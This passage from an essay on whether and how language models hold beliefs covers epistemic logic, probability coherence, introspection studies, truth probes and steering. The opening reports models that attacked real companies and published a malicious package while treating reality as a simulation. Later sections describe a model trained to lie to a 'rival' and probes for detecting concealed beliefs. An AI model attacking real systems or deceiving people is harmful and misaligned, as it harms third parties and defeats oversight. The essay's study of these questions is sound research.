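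Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, met many more such details than that and went on describing its surroundings as a simulation. When companies' security scanners installed the malicious package that it had published, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic later showed the outputs that the model had received, one at a time, to separate instances of the same model, and they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. An unnamed research model examined the question more carefully. It ran tests, found genuine security certificates, and still concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. Its reasoning described 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a separate instance classified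 66% of the same evidence that way. (Later in the run it recognised a real company and stopped attacking it.)

A ranking can represent this stubbornness. A replica of the entire internet is one large surprise that accounts for every realistic detail at once. If the replica counts as two surprises and a real connection as three, no number of realistic details will change the model's mind. The theory permits both this ranking and the earlier one, so it can describe a model that changes its mind or one that never does, but we can't use it to determine which one we have.

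The gap between 79% and 1% is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The separate instances saw each output without the preceding context, which included the statement that there was no internet access. They therefore had less reason to expect a simulation, so even reasonable judges would have differed somewhat. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 about its actions, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note. This difference is harder to justify, because whether operators will read an answer has no bearing on whether the internet is real.

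Its answers also changed over time. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible effects on the real world in about 88% of answers. This fell to nearly zero later in the run, then rose to about 40% after the software compressed the transcript to save space. Conditioning in Friedman and Halpern's sense can't explain that rise, because it assumes an agent that never forgets.

In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. This correction is needed even if the plausibility account is right, because that account defines belief by a plausibility ranking, which a model's statements may not express.

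### Probability and closure

The Lockean thesis counts a model as believing whatever it considers sufficiently probable. This conflicts with KD45 even when the probabilities are coherent, because beliefs in KD45 are closed under conjunction. Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.9 and a model gives two independent claims a probability of 0.92 each. It believes each claim but not their conjunction, which has a probability of 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.846.

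Friedman and Halpern identify the exact condition that a plausibility measure must satisfy for closure under conjunction. For any pairwise disjoint sets *A*, *B* and *C*, if *A* ∪ *B* is more plausible than *C*, and *A* ∪ *C* is more plausible than *B*, then *A* must be more plausible than *B* ∪ *C*. Probability violates this condition when each set has probability 1/3, since any two together are more probable than the third, but *A* is less probable than *B* ∪ *C*. Rankings by number of faults satisfy it because a set is as plausible as its most plausible member, and adding less plausible members does not make it more plausible.

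The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has proposed keeping the threshold but also requiring beliefs to be stable, meaning that their probability stays above the threshold when the agent conditions on any claim it doesn't disbelieve. This disqualifies both claims in our example. The model doesn't believe their conjunction, so it doesn't disbelieve that at least one of them is false. The probability that at least one is false is 0.1536, and given that, each claim has a probability of only 0.0736 / 0.1536 ≈ 0.48.

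So a model's judgments can fail closure without being incoherent, and a fairer test of coherence is whether its probabilities obey the laws of probability. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, about 160 texts, each of which had exactly one of three labels. For each label they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. When they took the probabilities from the first token of the answer, the sums differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 cases.

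Whether this violates axiom D depends on what "no" means. If answering "no" to a statement expresses belief in its negation, the model believed both the statement and its negation 196 times. If it expresses only a lack of belief, the model had no opinion in those cases, which KD45 allows. Li and colleagues also asked the model to write its probabilities as numbers, and the average error fell to 0.122. These probabilities tended to add up to more than 1, whereas the first-token probabilities usually added up to less. Both methods gave incoherent probabilities, and they disagreed with each other, so "the model's probability" is ambiguous unless we specify the method.

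Other researchers have tested how models respond to evidence. By Bayes' theorem, if *P*(*c*₁) and *P*(*c*₂) are the probabilities of two hypotheses and *x* is the evidence, then

log [*P*(*c*₁|*x*) / *P*(*c*₂|*x*)] − log [*P*(*c*₁) / *P*(*c*₂)] = log [*P*(*x*|*c*₁) / *P*(*x*|*c*₂)].

The left side is how much the model's belief changed when it saw the evidence, and the right side is how much it should have changed, given how likely the model thought the evidence was under each hypothesis. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured both sides separately in 6,460 cases. In one case, the two hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare and that it is Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers to read social observers.

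Imran and colleagues tested models from five families and found that the two sides were positively correlated in all of them. The correlation rose from 0.477 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.743 in a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and across all the models it closely tracked the logarithm of size (*r* = 0.906). But every model shifted less than Bayes' theorem required. In the models for which they report detailed figures, the average shift was between 30% and 48% of the required amount.

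A correlation can be high even when all the shifts are too small, so the trend with size doesn't mean that the larger models were close to ideal. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the results may not carry over. More fundamentally, a model that predicts which author a speaker will name is predicting text, and Imran and colleagues concede that such probabilities may not reflect beliefs that would guide action.

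In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) looked for probabilities inside the network instead. They studied 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For each model they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to estimate the probabilities that a statement was true, false or neither. The probe's output is evidence about the network's beliefs only if the probe passes further checks. The researchers counted a statement as believed if "true" was the most probable of the three.

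Dies and colleagues turned Leitgeb's stability requirement into a score. They combined each believed statement *P* with every other statement *x* that the model did not disbelieve, as in "Given *x*, *P*", and ran the probe on the result. The score is the fraction of these combinations in which *P* stayed above the threshold for belief. The typical model's average score was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. A statement meets Leitgeb's own standard only if it scores 1. The threshold was also lenient, because they set it at the lowest probability of any believed statement, which could be little more than a third.

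They then tested whether the probabilities were coherent. For instance, in the three-valued logic they used, "Given *x*, *P*" should never be more likely to be true than *P* alone. In every model and domain, at most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all the requirements exactly. But most were close. The median adjustment needed to make them coherent was between 0.015 and 0.062 per probability, depending on the domain.

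Stability was also somewhat related to behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired statements that a model believed about equally strongly but with different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then challenged its answer three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the probability of the original answer moved more for the less stable statements. Most of the individual results were uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one.

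These results fit a model whose judgments are roughly coherent, at least as measured by the probe, better than they fit KD45. KD45 has no notion of near consistency. An agent violates it by believing φ and believing that φ implies ψ without believing ψ, whether ψ falls just below the threshold for belief or far below it.

### Can models report their own states?

Axioms 4 and 5 concern an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. Plausibility models satisfy them as easily as *K* satisfies its own introspection laws. The ranking depends only on the local state, so even a controller with one bit of memory knows what it believes. Researchers who study introspection in language models require a model's reports about its internal states to depend on those states, which is a harder condition to meet.

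*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses concept injection as its main method. The researchers find a pattern of activations that represents a concept, add it to the network's activations while the network is running, and ask the model whether it notices anything. They know what they injected, so they can check the answer. The paper reports that models can sometimes answer correctly and describes this ability as limited and functional. It also warns that the results may not carry over to natural conditions, where nobody injects anything.

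Disturbing a model's activations might just make it more inclined to say "yes". But according to the review of earlier work in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Godet found that a model could still detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers. Lederman and Mahowald found that models could often tell that something unusual had happened but made up which concept it was. So a model that notices a disturbance may still be unable to report its content, which it would need to do to report a belief. Training helps with both detecting injections and naming the concept. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name the concept 71.2% of the time, on concepts not used in training.

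In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model's most likely answer when asked if someone had injected a concept was "no", whether or not someone had. Yet its intermediate layers contained a detectable signal of the injection, and better prompts raised its accuracy to as much as 84.0%. If the answer is the model's belief about itself, then before the better prompts the model was wrong about its own state after an injection. If the signal is the belief, the model believed that someone had injected a concept but answered "no".

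Plausibility models can't represent an agent that is wrong about its own beliefs. Belardinelli and Zhang count this as a defect, giving the example of an employer who professes to believe in gender equality but consistently favours one gender when hiring. The employer could be described as believing that one gender is better qualified while falsely believing that he or she doesn't believe this. Belardinelli and Zhang therefore return to arrows and impose no conditions on them. Their models allow for such an employer, and for a language model that is wrong about its own beliefs. But axiom K still holds, so both would believe everything that follows from what they believe.

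## Belief as a representation inside the network

KD45 and plausibility models describe what a system of beliefs would look like, but an engineer can't use them to find out which beliefs a particular network has. Many researchers look for those beliefs in the network's activations. It is fairly easy to test whether activations encode a fact. But a represented belief must also affect what the network does, and that is much harder to test.

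### Probes and interventions

The usual tool for testing whether activations encode a fact is a linear probe. To train one for truth, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run the network on each statement and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, as a vector *h*.
3. Choose a vector *w* and a number *b* so that *w* · *h* + *b* is positive for as many of the true statements, and negative for as many of the false ones, as possible.
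4. Apply the same *w* and *b* to statements left out of the training and count the correct classifications.

The network's weights don't change, and the probe has no access to the text. It only measures how far *h* lies in the direction *w*. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces probes to studies of grammar in the mid-2010s, which tested whether a layer's activations revealed information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. By 2019 this work had identified many kinds of information that activations contain.

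An intervention changes the activations while the network is running. The researcher can add a multiple of some direction to *h* (steering), subtract the part of *h* that lies along a direction (ablation), or replace some activations with those from another run (patching). The later layers then compute an output from the altered activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give an example in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. After the word "People", a language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". If we change its representation of "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become more probable. That result would show that later layers respond to the encoded plural, whereas a probe could show only that the activations encode it.

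### Probing the two-sensor controller

Both methods work on the two-sensor controller, which stores readings *x*₁ and *x*₂ but brakes based on *x*₁ alone. The linear probe in the table outputs "yes" when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5, and the non-linear probe outputs "yes" when *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ > 0.5.

| Stored readings | Obstacle? | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | no | no | does not brake |
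| (0, 1) | yes | yes | yes | does not brake |
| (1, 0) | yes | yes | yes | brakes |
| (1, 1) | no | yes (wrong) | no | brakes |

No linear probe gets more than three of the four cases right. Suppose a probe answers "yes" exactly when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *t*. It is right at (0, 0) only if *t* ≥ 0, and right at (1, 0) and (0, 1) only if *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*. If all three conditions hold, *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so it wrongly answers "yes" at (1, 1). A probe's score also depends on how often each case appears in the test. If both sensors read 1 in only 1% of tests, the linear probe in the table is right 99% of the time.

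The non-linear probe is always right because it compares the readings, which the controller never does. To test whether the controller uses the fact that there is an obstacle, we can flip one stored reading at a time and watch the brake. There are eight such flips, two for each stored pair, and each one changes whether the pair indicates an obstacle. Flipping the second reading never affects the brake. Flipping the first always does, but only half of those flips change it as we would expect if the controller responded to obstacles. Changing (0, 0) to (1, 0) makes the controller brake, and the pair now indicates an obstacle. Changing (0, 1) to (1, 1) also makes it brake, although the pair now indicates a clear road. The brake therefore changes as expected in two of the eight flips. It would do so in all eight if an engineer connected it to a circuit that compares the readings.

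### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside networks because the usual ways of measuring human belief don't work on them. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to report what they think. A language model can't receive payment, and it might not care about money even if it could. But researchers can read and change every number in an open-weight model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet before we call it a belief.

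The first is accuracy, meaning that the representation should be mostly correct on subjects where we expect the network to have true beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why a network succeeds at its tasks, and true beliefs do this best. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that it is tenable to require only reasonable beliefs, since a network trained on falsehoods would have good grounds for believing them, but they argue that reasonableness is much harder to test.

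A more practical problem is that the test statements have to be uncontroversial, and truth coincides with many other properties in such statements, such as being easy to verify online. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

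Coherence requires that the probabilities we read off a network roughly obey the laws of probability, that they survive rephrasing, and that the same method works for combinations of sentences. If we got very different probabilities for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", we wouldn't know what the network believed. We can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues used this idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to train probes without labels, by looking for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to 1.

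Many things besides belief are coherent. For example, the claims that are true in a possible world where Paris is in Germany are coherent with one another. Herrmann and Levinstein found that the method of Burns and colleagues was fragile when sentences contained negations, and they attributed this to the many structures that satisfy its requirement. The probes that Dies and colleagues used came close to coherence, but this alone doesn't make what they measured a belief.

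Uniformity means that the same way of decoding works for every subject. We need this in practice because we can check a probe only on questions whose answers we already know, and we want to use it on other questions. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found evidence against uniformity. The direction that separated true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated sentences.

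Uniformity across domains is the condition that has least to do with belief. If a network represented the truth about cities along one direction and the truth about medicines along another, and used both, it would be strange to deny that it had beliefs about cities and medicines. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that such a network would have beliefs in some sense, but say it would lack a single belief-like representation.

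Finally, the network must use the representation to guide its actions, as both common sense and decision theory take beliefs to do. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether a statement was true and shifting its activations from the "true" side to the "false" side. If such shifts systematically make the answers worse, the model was probably using the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a less direct test, in which someone going out in the rain asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should recommend the newspaper.

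The use condition is hard to test because beliefs don't determine behaviour without goals. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they say different things. A test of use therefore needs an assumption about the model's goals, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that no comprehensive test exists.

The two-sensor controller shows why the same representation must be both accurate and used to count as a belief. We could take the stored pair of readings to mean "obstacle" when they differ. This representation is always accurate, but the controller doesn't use it. Or we could take the first reading alone to mean "obstacle" when it is 1. The controller uses this representation, but it is wrong in two of the four cases, no better than chance. Neither is a belief about obstacles. The first reading does meet both conditions if we take it to represent only that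 the first sensor reads 1.

### Tacit knowledge

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a different criterion, for tacit knowledge, which *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies to language models. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires an internal structure that causes the behaviour that fits the rule, even if nobody can read the rule off that structure without a lot of interpretation. It is meant to fall between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if it looks the rule up in a database (a narrower sense than the one Halpern and colleagues define through algorithms), while a system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule for whatever reason.

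Budding lists Davies's three constraints, which are roughly as follows. Semantic description requires that we can describe the inputs and outputs by their meaning in a way that reveals a pattern. Syntactic structure requires that the inputs in the pattern share some internal property that the mechanism responds to. Causal systematicity requires that one common mechanism be responsible for all the cases.

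Two controllers can both brake exactly when there is an obstacle but work differently inside. One compares the readings and sends the result to the brake along a wire. The other has two separate circuits, one that brakes at (0, 1) and one that brakes at (1, 0). Only the first has a single mechanism behind both cases. Cutting its wire stops it from braking in either case, whereas cutting one circuit of the second leaves the other working. So only the first controller has tacit knowledge of the rule "brake when there is an obstacle". Our original controller doesn't conform to that rule, but it has tacit knowledge of "brake when the first reading is 1".

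Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his constraints. Budding argues that transformers can, and cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues as preliminary evidence. The researchers changed a model's internal association for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. The model then placed the tower in Berlin and wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. A single stored association seems to have influenced several different answers.

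Tacit knowledge requires the model to use the information, but not to decode information about cities and medicines in the same way. That seems right, for the reason given against uniformity. Tacit knowledge also doesn't require accuracy. If the original model tacitly knew that the tower is in Paris, then by the same standard the edited model tacitly "knows" that it is in Berlin, so "tacit belief" might be a better name. Because the concept applies to lasting structures, such as associations in the weights, it fits dormant beliefs better than the active ones that researchers use probes to find.

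### Correct answers behind wrong outputs

Since 2023, the most striking results have come from networks that give a wrong answer even though a probe can read the right one from their activations. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) call such errors procedural hallucinations when the prompt determines the answer. For example, a prompt might set one key to "apple" and another to "banana", with filler text after each, and then ask for the value of the first key. The filler repeats the wrong word, "banana", 12 times to make the task harder.

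With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered only 20% of 800 prompts correctly. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on half of the prompts to predict the correct word from the final layer. They tested it on prompts from the other half where the model had chosen a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates. The probe picked the right word in 74% of these cases, compared with about 2% by chance. At the middle layer, the figure was only 8%. With 512 tokens of filler, the model was always wrong, but the probe still picked the right word in 39% of the errors.

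Karim and colleagues describe the answer as "present but not used". They define the available information as the mutual information between the correct answer and the network's state, and the used information as the mutual information between the correct answer and the answer the network gives. But by this measure, the factors of a 600-digit number are "available" to a network that has just read it, just as the network counts as knowing them under *K*. The 74% is interesting because the probe is linear, so it can't do much computation of its own.

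It is also easy to misjudge where the network goes wrong. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), Ravulapalli and Chadha consider four quantities. *Z* is the correct answer, *R* is the network's final state, *S* is the list of scores that it computes from *R* for the candidate answers, and *Ẑ* is the candidate with the highest score. The conditional entropy *H*(*Z* | *R*) is the average uncertainty about *Z* that remains for an ideal observer who sees *R*. Since the network computes *S* from *R* and *Ẑ* from *S*, information can only disappear along the way:

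*H*(*Z* | *R*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *S*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *Ẑ*).

A probe of *R* can beat the network's answers even when no information about the fact is lost between *R* and the scores *S*. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Let *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let *R* = *Z*, and let the scores for the answers 0 and 1 be 0 and *Z* − 2. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the network always answers 0. Whenever *Z* is 1, the network is wrong and a probe of *R* is right. Yet *Z* can also be recovered exactly from the second score. Both *H*(*Z* | *R*) and *H*(*Z* | *S*) are zero, while *H*(*Z* | *Ẑ*), the uncertainty left given the network's answer, is one bit, so the information is lost only when the network picks the highest score.

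They then looked for a loss between *R* and *S* in the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, using prompts similar to those of Karim and colleagues, with six pairings to remember. On 193 trials that the model got wrong, a decoder trained on the final state found the right answer 14.0% of the time, and one trained on the scores found it 18.1% of the time. A more sensitive measure of the decoders' errors also showed no detectable difference. These results give no evidence of a loss, but they don't rule one out, because the decoders had only 20 training examples per answer.

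A model's scores for the next word can even carry information that is irrelevant to its answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures of simple objects to three models that accept images, and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes could read nearly everything about the scene from the activations. They could still reliably read the sphere's size and material from the highest next-word scores, although neither property was mentioned in the question or affected the answer.

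In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues measured how well a model knows a fact learned in training by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and counting how often the correct answer scored higher. In three open-weight models, scores from a probe of the activations favoured the correct answer more often than scores from the models' output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. Sometimes the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to supply it. This resembles recognising a name that one can't recall, except that the recognition comes from a probe the researchers trained on labelled answers.

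### Truth probes that invert

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe for truth can stop working when a model lies for a much simpler reason than the model having hidden or lost the truth. In the paper's game, the system prompt contains a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Reward training produced a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to the rival every time.

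Jayabahu scored probes by the probability that a random case with bit 1 gets a higher value than a random case with bit 0, so a perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival, which means it almost always ranked the two cases in the wrong order. In conversations with the ally, the true bit and the answer the game requires are identical, so the training data can't determine which of the two the probe reads. With the rival they are opposites, so the same probe's score for the truth and its score for the required answer must add up to 1. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 with the rival, but it also had about twice as many training examples.

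A probe that scores perfectly with the ally can still fail with the rival. Jayabahu compared two probes for one version of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. Both scored perfectly with the ally, but on the same conversations with the rival, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Bürger and colleagues found a similar problem with negation in 2024. A direction trained only on affirmative statements mixes truth with a signal for whether the sentence is negated, and adding negated statements to the training data separates the two. The differences that Marks and Tegmark found therefore do not necessarily mean that networks lack a general truth direction.

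The prompt states the bit, so even the perfect probe might only be detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tested a bit that the model must infer as well. One prompt gives the lengths of two queues, 74 for P and 21 for Q, and defines the bit as 1 if P has fewer items than Q. Other prompts swap the lengths or replace "fewer" with "more". The bit depends on which queue is longer and which word the rule uses, just as an obstacle depends on the two sensors, so no linear probe could compute it from those two facts alone.

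In a version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. When the bit was stated, the probe was perfect by layer 4. The delay suggests that the network works out the bit in its middle layers. This is an advance on *K*, under which the network counts as knowing the bit as soon as it has read the prompt. It isn't yet evidence of a hidden belief, because these models didn't lie reliably. In a second run, the Gemma model deceived the rival in only 54.5% of cases, and three attempts to train a model to lie consistently on this task failed.

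Probes for correctness may also track something other than truth. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They trained some on questions where the model gave the correct answer more probability, and others on questions where it gave the wrong answer more. The labels were right in both cases. They tested the probes on new questions, using four models and three datasets, against a baseline of choosing the answer whose text the model gave the highest probability. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the first kind of probe did better than the baseline and the second kind did worse.

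Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which answer the model gave a higher probability. In Qwen2.5-7B, one such probe chose the correct answer to 78% of new science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline. These probes seem to track which answer the model gives a higher probability, and that answer is often correct.

A belief is what the network takes to be true, so a probe that makes the same mistakes as the network is a better candidate for detecting beliefs than one that tracks the truth. But such a probe could not reveal a belief that differs from the answer the model favours, which is what researchers hope to find when they suspect a model of lying.

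### Reading a fact and changing an answer

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) combined probes and interventions on Minerva-7B, a model trained largely on Italian and English text. When a question presupposed a falsehood and asked about something else, the model's answer was consistent with the falsehood for 18 of 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, this happened for only one to four facts. Davide and Collovà also collected 25 prompts where the model answered in line with a falsehood even though the correct word ranked in the top ten in a reading of its intermediate layers.

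Removing the direction of the false word from layers 19 to 29 restored the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases and made the answer worse in three. Removing a random direction restored none. Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe on 640 other prompts to tell true premises from false ones, and it reached an accuracy of 0.77. Removing the probe's direction changed only three outputs and restored no correct answers. They conclude that being able to decode a fact linearly doesn't imply causal control over the model's output.

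The conclusion is correct, as the two-sensor controller shows, but the experiment gives it little support. The probe's accuracy reached 0.77 at layer 10 but was only about 0.61 at layers 19 to 29, where the experiment removed its direction. The experiment also used the wrong prompts. If a model uses a signal that means "this premise is false", the signal should help it resist falsehoods, so removing it should cause new errors rather than correct old ones. Testing whether the model uses the signal would have required removing it on prompts where the model had resisted the falsehood.

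Interventions along a probe's direction can also fail for a more general reason. Suppose one activation is *a* = fact + noise, where the fact is 0 or 1, and another is *b* = noise, with the same noise in both. The best probe computes *a* − *b*, which cancels the noise. If the later layers read only *a*, they still use the fact, but the best way to influence them is to push *a* alone. Pushing along the probe's direction raises *a* and lowers *b*, so part of the push has no effect on those layers.

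Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two:

*w*(λ) ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ sets how much Σ affects the result. In the example, if the noise has variance 1, the formula gives the direction (1 + λ, −1). This direction approaches the best probe, (1, −1), as λ approaches 0, and the direction of Δμ, (1, 0), as λ grows.

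In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on Jayabahu's scale. But steering along the probes' directions shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along Δμ, when both disturbed predictions for unrelated text equally. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison for truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each model. Directions closer to Δμ steered better in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and depth, though for sentiment the best probe steered about as well as Δμ.

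A network may still be using a fact even if steering along a probe's direction has no effect. Jayabahu's consistent liar gives the opposite of the bit every time, so its answer must depend on the bit. Yet steering along the perfect probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

Successful steering doesn't prove that a model uses a representation either. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations of Pythia-1.4B away from the answer the model gave and towards the answer a probe had decoded. This repaired 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random push, and raised accuracy over all trials from 32% to 75%. But each push was half as long as the activation vector, and they say that the result doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction. Similarly, we could stop our vehicle from hitting obstacles by attaching a separate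 device that compares the readings and writes a 1 into the first whenever they differ, even though the original controller never used the comparison.

### Unspoken beliefs or unused information

When a probe finds the right answer inside a model that outputs a wrong one, the model may believe the right answer and not say it. Or it may only carry the information, as the controller carries the second reading, and have no belief about the matter or a false one. The probe's accuracy is equally compatible with both interpretations.

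The errors that Karim and colleagues studied fall between these. They compared runs with harmless filler to runs where the filler repeated the wrong word, and patched activations from the harmless runs into the others. In the three models they patched, replacing the output of a single late attention layer recovered up to 18%, 23% and 36% of the lost preference for the correct word. Replacing the output of the late feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, often weakened that preference further. So unlike the controller's second reading, the right answer seems to have a route to the output. The repeated word may just outweigh it, much as someone who knows that a friend has moved may still drive to the old address out of habit.

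We would call the driver's knowledge a belief because it shows up in other things she does. She writes the new address on letters and can give it to anyone who asks. We could test the model the same way by asking it, after the same filler, whether the first key's value is a fruit or what letter it begins with. If the model answers these questions correctly while getting the word itself wrong, the information guides some of its behaviour. If it fails at all of them, only the probe is using the information.

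A researcher could make the test stricter by intervening to replace the encoding of "apple" with that of "cherry". If the encoding is a belief, the model's answers about the fruit's first letter, colour and size should all change to fit cherries. An intervention that only makes the word "cherry" more likely changes what the model says but not what it believes. The Eiffel Tower edit passes this kind of test, since the edited model connected the tower with the Brandenburg Gate. Removing a false word from Minerva-7B doesn't pass, because Davide and Collovà checked only whether the right answer came back.

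It also matters why the model doesn't give the right answer. Someone who conceals a belief will usually reveal it when the reason for concealing it disappears. Jayabahu's liar fits this pattern, as it reports the same bit truthfully to the ally and falsely to the rival, and its answer depends on the bit both times. In Karim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, errors depended on the amount and kind of filler. With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the right pairing every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This looks like a failure of retrieval rather than concealment. It doesn't show that the model believed the right answer all along, since it may just have copied the new reminder.

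There is reasonably good evidence that Jayabahu's liar has an unspoken belief, though it comes mostly from the pattern of answers and hardly at all from the probe. It is safer to describe the other gaps as unused or outcompeted information until someone shows that the same encoding guides a range of answers.

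## Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationists hold that belief always consists in patterns of behaviour, such as the answers that Jayabahu's liar gave to allies and rivals. On their view, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict what it does, assuming that it is rational and acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. The system's internal workings matter only through their effect on behaviour.

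### Dennett's intentional stance

The best-known version of this view is Daniel Dennett's. To take the "intentional stance" towards a system, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts anything that we can predict and explain in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". In a line quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett wrote that a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

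Almost any single action fits some combination of beliefs and desires, so the view needs a standard for when a prediction is good enough. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives a rough one, which people meet and apples don't. It requires the hypothesis that a system has certain beliefs and desires to make accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise, and to be sufficiently simpler than the alternatives.

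Treating belief as a pattern in behaviour is useful for opaque networks because an engineer doesn't have to find a representation in the activations or decide what it means. The engineer can also study a model whose weights are secret. On this view, networks with quite different weights can share a belief if they act alike.

An outside observer ascribes these beliefs, as with *K*, but uses different evidence. *K* depends on which situations are compatible with the system's state, while belief, for an interpretationist, depends on what the system does in those situations. So a language model that has just read a factoring question believes the answer, on this view, only if some of its behaviour reflects that answer.

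### Interpreting the two-sensor controller

Suppose the controller's goal is to stop for obstacles and otherwise keep moving. If we say it believes there is an obstacle exactly when the first sensor reads 1, we predict its action correctly in all four cases, compared with only two if we say it believes this exactly when the readings differ. The first hypothesis is better whether the controller stores both readings or only the first, because the two versions behave identically. So at (0, 1), the controller that stores both readings knows that there is an obstacle but believes that the way is clear.

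Dennett's recipe doesn't give this answer directly. An agent that wants to avoid obstacles and has both readings ought to conclude from (0, 1) that there is an obstacle, so the recipe predicts that the vehicle will brake. When the vehicle drives on, we have to either lower our estimate of its rationality or suppose that it never noticed the second reading.

Behaviour also doesn't settle what the belief is about. As with the algorithm we ascribed to the controller earlier, we could just as well say that the belief is about the first sensor, and that the controller wants to brake whenever that sensor reads 1. Test drives can't distinguish this interpretation from the one about obstacles, because the change in the desire compensates for the change in the belief. We prefer the interpretation about obstacles because we know what the brake is for.

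A simpler explanation, which mentions neither beliefs nor desires, is also available: the first reading controls the brake. By the standard above, the controller probably has no beliefs. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* contrasts such cases with an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but in all of them the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A language model is more like the animal in this respect, since nobody has a short mechanical description of what it does.

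### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

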